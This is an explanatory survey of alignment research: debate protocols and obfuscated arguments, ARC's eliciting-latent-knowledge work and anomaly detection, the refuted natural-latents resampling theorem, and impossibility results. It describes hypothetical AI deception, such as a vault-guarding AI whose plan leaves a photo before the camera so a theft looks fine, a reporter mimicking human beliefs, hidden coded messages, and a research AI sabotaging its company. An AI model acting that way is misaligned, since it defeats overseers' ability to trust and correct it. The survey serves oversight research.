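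Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 100 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Checking every number in the range would take about 10³⁰ tests.

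However, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, which may require him to count the primes himself. "Optimal play" therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, describing their complexity results as "analogies only" and saying they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Hidden errors in human debates

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people. Debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of careful reasoning but found the physics hard. Dishonest debaters discovered a series of tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later adopt whichever meaning was convenient. To block this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater (or,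 with humans, a teammate) who hasn't seen the rest of the debate. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate to problems beyond PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano could not block one trick. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find. They named this the obfuscated argument problem and published it, writing that they had no fix.

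Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps because she has a sound argument for the opposite answer, but all 1,000 steps look equally plausible to her. If she challenges one at random, she finds the flaw in about one debate in 1,000. The dishonest debater wins the rest, so training rewards lying. The honest debater would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once.

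The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. In a sound argument of 1,000 steps, any step the judge checks will be right, and in the flawed one, a step checked at random will be right 999 times in 1,000. In both cases one debater insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge will accept some false conclusions if it trusts such arguments, but distrusting them would make it reject every true conclusion that needs a long argument.

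Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for producing these arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater then splits each claim in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

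Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion with a humanly understandable argument, even an exponentially long one, but they now called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, people can trust debate only for problems in the class MA. In these problems, the correct answer has a proof that is short enough to write out in full and that a polynomial-time checker with access to random numbers can verify.

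Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with pointing out this difficulty years earlier, when they noted that optimal play might be computationally infeasible, although the link they gave led to a Google document that at least one reader could not open. Barnes and Christiano added the finding that people could regularly create such situations in ordinary-language debates. Their evidence came from a small group of debaters and one subject area. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts was told that the team had not tested this systematically.

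### Doubly-efficient debate

Another reader suggested making both debaters write out their whole argument before the debate starts. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which limits the method to MA. Three years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) developed a rigorous theory of debates of this kind.

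In their simplest protocol, the first debater writes out every step of the work in a form that a person could check. The second debater claims that one step is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example with 1,000 steps, the honest debater no longer has to guess, because she can find the bad step by predicting what a person would say about each one. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest side needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to a human doesn't depend on the length of the task.

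People don't always give the same answer, so a second protocol has the first debater state probabilities. For example, an AI reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn might leave out one study and predict that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of human answers needed now grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly small shifts in human judgement can affect the final result. This saves human effort only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million samples of human judgement, although the constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary.

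The 2023 protocols re-establish the central claim of 2018, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, for debaters with realistic computing power. However, they no longer cover exponentially long arguments. The debaters must be able to produce a complete argument that a patient human could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the obfuscated argument problem among their open questions.

A 2024 follow-up post by the same team, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why this restriction could matter in practice. An AI may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than a human could follow. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 that a person could check. The complete argument then has a million steps. Expanding only the disputed step would cut the writing to 2,000 steps, but the honest debater would have to know which of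 the first 1,000 to dispute, which is the hidden error problem again. The team considered letting the honest debater test its opponent with related problems to which it had secretly planted a solution, but this worked only in some cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

The next repair asks less of the second debater. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Each round has three steps:

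1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.

Alice gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, Bob's previous estimate is compared with human judgement instead. The stakes rise each round, so one late success outweighs all earlier losses.

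Bob no longer has to find the error. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, he can give every step a 99.9% chance of being correct. Alice will almost certainly pick a correct step, where his estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she earns almost nothing.

The protocol has two guarantees. Soundness means that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without using vastly more computing power than she does. Completeness means that an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ.

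Suppose a claim counts as true if most studies in a field support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. An argument in which every step must hold is more fragile, and with ten subclaims its ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. If the 1,000 steps form three levels of ten, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

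The 2025 protocol restores the ability to explore a large argument without writing all of it out, but it doesn't cover long chains of reasoning with no redundancy. These include mathematical proofs, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested sending to proof-checking software instead. The guarantee applies to average performance over many questions, not to each individual question. The result is also far from a practical training method. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten, and the proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody can run, because every step requires the correct answers.

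The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error. Three researchers found it, repaired the proof and joined the paper as co-authors. The corrected version appeared in July 2026, about thirteen months after the original. Unlike the flaw in the natural-latents theorem, this error did not invalidate the result.

### Objections on the forum

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and the most substantial criticism came from Barnes. She was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed it would be changed, though the corrected version still carries it. She also argued that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She wrote that it had always been possible to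 stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones.

Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute replied that the new work should significantly change the views of most people who knew of the problem. Irving, who had moved to the same institute, agreed with Barnes. He added that later experiments on scalable oversight had too little statistical power to detect the problem, so their failure to find it is poor evidence that it is rare.

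Barnes also saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might rarely arise in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Or someone might design a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would have known where to look if there had been a flaw. For instance, a mathematician can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is wrong, but nobody can see at a glance which range of numbers contains a factor of a large integer.

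Other readers questioned the assumptions about the participants. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory treats them as the same model or very similar ones, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is stronger. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, which Alice could exploit by steering the debate towards claims that people misjudge. Irving called this a big issue, because debate is a faster way to carry out an evaluation that people could in principle do in full, and if their judgements are systematically wrong, the full evaluation would be wrong too. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias.

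Barnes was right about the original examples. When every step matters, the honest prover still gains almost nothing by giving a sound argument of 1,000 steps. The protocol adds a way to stop the dishonest prover from benefiting, which earlier recursive debates lacked.

### A limit on further repairs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-authored, finds that better rules mostly cannot rescue these fragile arguments. It first offers a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

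Suppose Alice says that two thirds of studies support her claim, when in fact most do not. At least a quarter of the studies she counts must then not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If she claims only 50 supporting studies out of 99, a single mistake could reverse the result, and she loses for relying on such a narrow margin. Over *d* rounds, Bob exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, and repeating the debate makes detection nearly certain. This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

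Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol of this general type can do fundamentally better. If the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions, the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^*d*. For the chain of 1,000 steps in three levels of ten, ρ^*d* is 10³, or 1,000. To be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not there is a hidden flaw, a checker must ask at least 900 questions. This count includes Bob's own predictions of what a human would say. The theorem shows that the open problem Barnes and Christiano published has no solution in this setting.

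Like other theorems of its kind, the theorem does not show which assumption to drop. Some classical results on interactive proofs avoid such limits by examining the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, since it would require something like reading the code of a person's mind. They leave open whether Bob could exploit limits on Alice's computing power.

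Using a single AI instead of two debaters doesn't remove the difficulty. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have one AI prove its answers to a verifier. Their method works if errors in a small fraction of the human judgements wouldn't change the result, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure. The first condition is closely related to stability. The main result of *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is that the judge needs to read very few bits of a debate, but hidden errors are hard to find for reasons other than reading time.

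### An assumption in a safety case

In May 2025, a month before the prover-estimator preprint, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had already included the problem in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considered a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argued that debate training could make the AI honest in all but a small share of cases, that continued training could keep it that way, and that the setting could tolerate the remaining errors.

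The forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* reduces the plan to a sum in which one term is a "solution to obfuscated arguments". The plan has three key assumptions. The AI must not avoid successful strategies during training in order to keep its behaviour from changing, human judgements must be good enough, and there must be "no obfuscated arguments". For the last assumption, the plan relies on a forthcoming protocol, which needs stability. The researchers did not think that anyone could yet make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

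This is a good way to build a negative result into later work. Readers of the sketch can see that the safety case fails without a solution to the problem, and researchers know what they would have to establish. But the short heading covers several separate conditions. The protocol's proof must be correct, the debaters must be evenly matched, and enough of the important questions must have stable arguments. The proof was incorrect for the first thirteen months after the preprint appeared.

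A footnote in the sketch also needs revising. It explains that safety doesn't directly require stability, because the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that changes if the debaters make an argument stable by combining many pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on those pieces being independent, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are. For example, three studies that share a faulty dataset would look like three separate reasons to believe a claim.

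An assumption may also remain untested after it has been named. A 2026 experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, refers to the safety case and its assumption about obfuscated arguments, but tests only whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers.

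## Two research programmes and the counterexamples they met

Debate relies on a second AI to expose what the first one hides. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate paper, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC's first large project took a more direct approach, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe.

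### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating locks, doors and robot arms. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to the owners. The search may find a sequence in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks perfect. The predictor may well have had to represent the theft to forecast this video, but nobody sees that part of the calculation.

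The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. One translates the predictor's knowledge into plain answers. The other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people are right, which includes every training example, but differ in the case of the photograph.

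### Builder and breaker

ARC worked through the problem on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible world, and a possible predictor inside it, for which this training would produce the wrong reporter. The builder has to fix the proposal or drop it.

Suppose the builder suggests better-informed supervisors, such as experts with AI assistants, who could label harder cases correctly. The breaker replies that the predictor may still contain information the experts and their assistants can't work out. The builder might then penalize complicated reporters, hoping that reading the answer from the predictor is simpler than imitating a person. But the predictor may represent the world in terms nothing like human concepts. Translating those terms into "diamond" and "vault" could take a longer program than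 imitating a person, so the penalty would favour the reporter that imitates a person.

The game is a strict test, because the breaker only has to describe a case that could happen, not show that it is likely. A strategy that fails might still work on every model anyone builds, so these counterexamples refute a guarantee but leave the strategy's practical value open. Finding one takes an afternoon and no computing power, so the breaker can defeat a proposal before anyone has built on it.

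In January 2022 ARC offered outsiders prizes for new ELK strategies. An entry did not have to solve ELK, but it had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already published. According to ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None of the entries solved the problem in the worst case.

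Many entries shared a few basic ideas, which ARC published with counterexamples. One family of proposals would train the reporter to be useful to another AI, on the theory that accurate answers are more useful than comforting ones. But the reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words, using a code that the other AI learns to read, while the plain meaning of its answers still misleads people. ARC did learn some new tricks and objections from the contest. It also published the number of attempts along with the successes, which institutes rarely do.

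### From honest reports to unusual explanations

ARC then turned to an approach that does not require translating the model's concepts into human ones. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano proposed looking for an explanation of why the predicted video shows a diamond on the training examples, where the diamond really is there. When a new plan also produces a reassuring video, a detector would check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If the video shows a photograph of the diamond instead, the explanation should fail and the detector would raise an alarm.

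This needs a precise definition of an explanation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) suggested heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, and a new argument can revise it. As part of the same effort, ARC conjectured that surprising regularities have short explanations, and its researchers said the agenda partly rests on this conjecture.

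Low probability estimation is a second use for such explanations. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would miss this about 99.9% of the time. ARC hoped to estimate the probability from the model's structure, without having to find a bad input. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a simple version in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, using small transformers and outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations, which were closest to ARC's aim, did better than random sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the behaviour and then corrects the estimate for the search, did better still. This was a partial success for ARC, because the best method still had to find bad inputs.

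In spring 2025 David Matolcsi, who had formerly worked at ARC, published a series of LessWrong posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He described unsolved problems in the search for explanations, in anomaly detection and in low probability estimation.

Each part is difficult. A language model's weights explain why it completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", but the answer is accurate because of a fact about the world, so a full explanation of the model's accuracy would have to include many such facts. An anomaly detector has to distinguish harmless new mechanisms from bad ones, since a guard who moves the diamond to a different stand also changes why it appears on camera. A probability estimate needs a formal test for catastrophe and a description of the inputs the model will receive. If the description is wrong, an estimate of one in a billion may be of little use.

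By the end of that year, ARC had narrowed its goal to matching or beating random sampling at estimating what a neural network does on average. Eric Neyman of ARC wrote in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that he considered this goal more concrete than the earlier ones and that progress had been faster since ARC adopted it.

ARC wants to calculate a whole network's average output without running the network, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single artificial neuron gives a simple example. Suppose the neuron receives a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Estimating its average output from 10,000 random runs typically gives an error of about 0.006. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. A short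 calculation gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron.

This goal is much easier to test than ELK, since anyone can compare two estimates with the right answer. But it is also far from solving ELK, because a method could match sampling on every network and still not reveal whether the diamond is in the vault. Even very small trained networks have proved hard to explain. Jacob Hilton of ARC published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as a set of models that nobody had yet fully explained.

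### The resampling theorem

The second programme, natural latents, addresses whether an AI's concepts will correspond to human ones, a problem ELK also raises. John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which a hidden variable in one mind must have a counterpart in another.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work gave the example of the temperature in a bathroom, which affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about your skin by looking at the mirror. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Once you have checked either the mirror or your skin, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking the other, which they call redundancy. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

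The mirror and the goose pimples together still don't tell you the exact temperature, so temperature is a stochastic latent here. A deterministic latent is one you can determine from either observation alone, such as whether the room is in the range where mirrors fog, though another reader noted that this example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures. Deterministic latents are more useful for the programme because a stochastic one can include any amount of irrelevant noise. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one that is almost as good also exists.

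*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which they posted on 21 August 2025, supplied a step towards that proof. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

This is the average penalty for predicting with the distribution *Q* when the truth is *P*. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the two observed variables and Λ the hidden one. The theorem assumes that the penalty for predicting Λ from either observed variable alone, instead of from both, is at most ε. Let Λ′ be a fresh sample that replaces Λ and is drawn using only *X*₂. By construction, *X*₂ alone predicts Λ′ as well as both variables do. According to the theorem, the penalty for predicting Λ′ from *X*₁ alone is at most 9ε.

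The proof had three steps:

1. Shrink the errors. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability *p* and is otherwise a meaningless constant. Every error then shrinks by exactly the factor *p*, so a bound that holds for tiny errors holds for all errors.
2. Switch to a simpler measure. For tiny errors, treat the KL divergence as 2Σ(√*P* − √*Q*)², which is twice a squared distance in ordinary geometry.
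3. Add up the distances. Three short hops lead from the prediction based on *X*₂ to the new prediction based on *X*₁. Each has length at most √(ε/2), so the whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long. Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

The first step is correct, and so is the geometry in the third. Jeremy Gillen commented beneath the post that the first step felt like magic and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", though everything else made sense to him.

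### Where the proof fails

The second step fails because the first step shrinks probabilities without changing their ratio. If an event is 100 times as likely under *P* as under *Q*, the KL divergence stays about 2.2 times as large as its geometric substitute, however small both probabilities become. If the event is a million times as likely, the divergence stays about 6.4 times as large, and this factor grows without limit as the probability ratio increases.

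When Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported this in mid-October, the first reply in the *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* thread was that the flaw might not be fatal, because the discarded term is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero. The probability does go to zero, but the terms the proof kept go to zero at the same rate, so the discarded term never becomes negligible. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the problem in their next update.

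A strengthened version of Gillen and Harwood's counterexample used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. A much simpler distribution has the same effect. Let *b* be a very small number:

| *X*₁ | *X*₂ | Λ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 2*b* |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | *b* |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | *b* |

Here Λ always equals *X*₁, so knowing *X*₁ leaves no uncertainty about Λ. Knowing *X*₂ leaves uncertainty only when *X*₂ is 1, since Λ is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average uncertainty given *X*₂ is 2*b* ln 2, or about 1.39*b*.

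Now resample. Whenever *X*₂ is 1, a coin toss decides Λ′. Someone who sees only that *X*₁ is 0 will give Λ′ = 1 a probability of about *b*/2, because the first row is so much more common than the second. In the second row, though, Λ′ is 1 half the time. KL divergence punishes this kind of surprise severely, and the average cost comes to about *b*(½ ln(1/*b*) + 0.15). With *b* at one in a million, the new error is about 5 times the old one. With *b* at one in a trillion it is about 10 times, which breaks the ninefold bound, and it keeps growing as *b* shrinks. (The theorem assumes that every combination has some positive probability, but replacing the zeros with sufficiently tiny numbers changes these figures as little as one likes.)

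In this example the bound holds until *b* falls below about two in 100 billion. An ordinary numerical search is unlikely to look there.

### A different measure of error

On 31 October 2025 Lorell posted a replacement, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

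JS(*P*‖*Q*) = ½*D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½*D*(*Q*‖*M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

Because *M* contains half of each distribution, an event that is common under one can't be extremely rare under *M*. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, and a rare, surprising event can't dominate the total. In the three-row example, resampling reduces the JS error from about 0.43*b* to about 0.39*b*.

The square root of the JS divergence also behaves like a distance, so Lorell could add up hops directly, without shrinking anything first. Call the original redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and the mediation error ε₃. If the new variable is a sample drawn using *X*₁, its first redundancy error is zero, and the other two errors are at most

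(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)²

If all three original errors are 0.01, each of these bounds is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. Lorell also gave a looser bound that is easier to use, 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃), which comes to 0.15. The 0.09 bounds are nine times the original errors, as in the withdrawn theorem, but the two theorems measure error in different units. The new theorem also covers mediation, which the old one left out.

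Lorell tested the bounds numerically on three binary variables, and they held. This is weak support because the false theorem had survived a similar search, so confidence in the bounds has to rest on the proof. Lorell was also unsure about the larger question of whether JS divergence is the right measure, and wrote that the programme needed a firmer reason for choosing any particular one. In the comments, one reader defended KL divergence, arguing that it measures the extra loss from predicting the world with the wrong model, and that this loss should push different minds towards the same concepts. Changing the measure saved the statement about resampling but removed some of the original reason for caring about that statement.

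### What had depended on the theorem

One day after posting the resampling theorem, Wentworth and Lorell used it in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where they claimed to prove the conjecture behind the $500 bounty. They used resampling to get a latent that met one redundancy condition exactly. They then considered latents for which reducing any one error would increase another, and showed that merging some of these latents' values makes them deterministic. When a reader asked how they had thought of using such latents, the reply was that these latents don't always have the structure the proof needs, so the resampling step was essential.

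The problem had held them up for three or four months. They closed the bounty, planned to drop stochastic latents almost entirely, and expected to build nearly all their later work on natural latents on the new proof. The proof depended on resampling, so it failed when resampling did.

The damage to the next paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), was smaller. Its main theorem shows that if one variable mediates between the observations, and each observation alone determines a second variable, then the first variable determines the second. Intuitively, whatever the observations share must pass through the mediator, and this reasoning doesn't involve resampling. Wentworth and Lorell had instead used the lost proof to justify writing about deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality", as they explained in the forum post that accompanied the paper. They later withdrew this claim in an update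 to the post.

Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove the conjecture themselves. In a progress note, Harwood pointed out that two crude deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, whose only error is the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. The other copies one of the variables, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about that variable once the other is known. If no stochastic latent could have much less error than the best of these, the conjecture would follow.

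In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) reported that this approach had not yet worked. A reader then showed that it couldn't work in general, using two random strings of 2*k* bits that share their first *k* bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but the constant and both copies each have an error of *k* bits. This ruled out the approach but not the conjecture, which Harwood and Gillen still believed. In all their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

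On 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell posted a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a constant *C* times that of any stochastic one, for any two variables with finitely many values. This proves the conjecture in KL divergence, the measure Wentworth and Lorell had wanted from the start. The resampling theorem remains false in that measure.

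The constant was 1,771, compared with roughly 9 in the withdrawn proof. For two binary variables, the better of Harwood's crude latents never has an error above about 0.35, so a bound with a constant of 1,771 adds information only when the stochastic errors total less than about 0.0002. Readers working with AI models then lowered the constant to 698 and later to 96, which raised that threshold to about 0.0036. Another reader showed that the constant cannot be lower than 1.948, which meant that the numerical searches had again slightly underestimated the worst case.

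A machine-checked proof can still establish the wrong statement if someone translated the conjecture into Lean incorrectly. One reader had already written an independent translation and confirmed that the new proof covers it too. But the proof explains very little. Lorell did not try to put it into prose, and several readers thought a smaller constant would be worth having mainly because its proof might show why the result is true. An AI model supplied a counterexample to a stricter version of the conjecture, in which the deterministic latent can have no more mediation error than the stochastic one. The reader who had suggested that version accepted the counterexample.

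### Counterexamples before and after publication

ARC's counterexamples to ELK proposals did little damage, because the builder expected them and nobody had relied on the proposals yet. The flaw in the resampling theorem went unreported for about eight weeks, during which Wentworth and Lorell closed a bounty and wrote a paper on the assumption that the conjecture was settled. But their theorem was precise enough for two people outside the programme to refute it with arithmetic. Nobody can check by computer whether a predictor might use concepts too foreign to translate, as one of ARC's counterexamples supposes, so a researcher who finds that scenario far-fetched can keep working on the strategy it was meant to rule out.

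The two programmes also gave up different things. ARC kept its worst-case standard but changed its goal several times, from getting honest answers to detecting unusual explanations to estimating averages accurately. Each goal was easier to state than the last, but further from the original question of whether the diamond was still in the vault. Wentworth and Lorell changed their measure of error instead of their goal. Within a year they had recovered the main result in the original measure, though with a much larger constant.

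Some corrections were easier to find than others. The counterexample and the replies to it appeared directly beneath the resampling theorem, and Lorell opened the replacement post by saying the earlier one was wrong and crediting Gillen and Harwood. But in June 2026 the body of the original post still presented the theorem as proved, with no warning above the comments. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* also opened without a warning that month, about eight months after its proof had failed. It now begins with a notice that one step was invalid and that a new proof exists. Since the notice mentions both, Wentworth and Lorell can't have written it in its present form before August.

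Their programme made some provision for refutation. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a related bounty from May 2025, offered partial payment for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ended hope of any similar theorem. Gillen and Harwood had planned to try for the earlier bounty, but the supposed proof appeared just before they started. They worked through it anyway, for practice and to see whether they could improve the bound, and found the flaw after about 20 hours.

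## General impossibility theorems and theorems cited as evidence of danger

The counterexample to the resampling theorem damaged one research programme, but some theorists claim to have proved that nobody can verify, contain or align advanced AI by any method. If they are right, most of the work described so far is futile. Their proofs need the same checking as proofs that a safety method works.

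### Five kinds of limit

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort dozens of impossibility theorems into five categories. They trace most of the theorems to a mismatch in size, such as trying to cover infinitely many situations with a finite set of observations.

| Category | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Some truths have no proof, and some questions have no algorithm | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt |
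| Indistinguishability | Different inner workings produce the same data | Behaviour alone may not reveal a person's preferences |
| Induction | Many rules fit the same finite experience | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Trade-offs | Reasonable demands conflict | No voting rule meets a short list of fairness conditions (Arrow's theorem) |
| Intractability | A method exists but needs too much time or memory | Checking some properties of large neural networks |

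Some of these limits are easy to avoid. The induction example, the no-free-lunch theorem, holds only if every possible problem is equally likely, and real problems have structure that a learner can exploit. Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded only that the deductive results, which sound the most absolute, "deny 100%-guarantees for security", which leaves open any guarantee short of certainty.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

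Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, applied this to AI by treating alignment as a property of the outputs a system gives for its inputs. The argument runs as follows:

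1. Suppose a checker correctly labels every program as aligned or misaligned.
2. Take any program *P*. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it ever finishes.
3. Write a new program that first runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, behaves exactly like a known aligned system.
4. If *P* finishes, the new program is aligned. If *P* never finishes, the new program never outputs anything.
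5. If permanent silence counts as misaligned, the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether *P* finishes. If silence counts as aligned, put a known misaligned system in step 3, and the verdict reveals it again.
6. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist.

The argument depends on its first step, which requires the checker to handle every program. That includes programs that someone built to defeat it, such as ones whose safety depends on an unsolved puzzle.

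*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) uses a similar argument. It argues that nobody could guarantee containment even in a best case where people had already written down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which points out that similar reasoning would seem to make all programs unpredictable, yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Engineers have also proved that an entire operating system does what its designers specified.

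Engineers can work around Rice's theorem because they choose which programs to write. A reply in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* noted that languages such as Idris and Coq have type systems that accept only programs certain to halt. These type systems also reject some harmless programs. Engineers can also ask a narrower question. The Alignment Forum's explainer *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which they can answer by running it for five steps.

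Melo and colleagues accept all this and propose building systems from a finite set of operations with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many provably aligned systems. They also suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces bad ones with an approved default. The filter works for any system that halts, but the difficulty then lies in writing a judge that recognizes bad outputs.

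The journal article *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) claims that if a system always halts, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true of the paper's main example, a network whose inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, because a checker can try all 2^*L* of them. In practice, 300 bits already allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. The claim is false if inputs can be any length. For example, a program can take a number *n*, run some other program for *n* steps, and misbehave only if the other program has finished by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when the other program never finishes, which no algorithm can decide in general.

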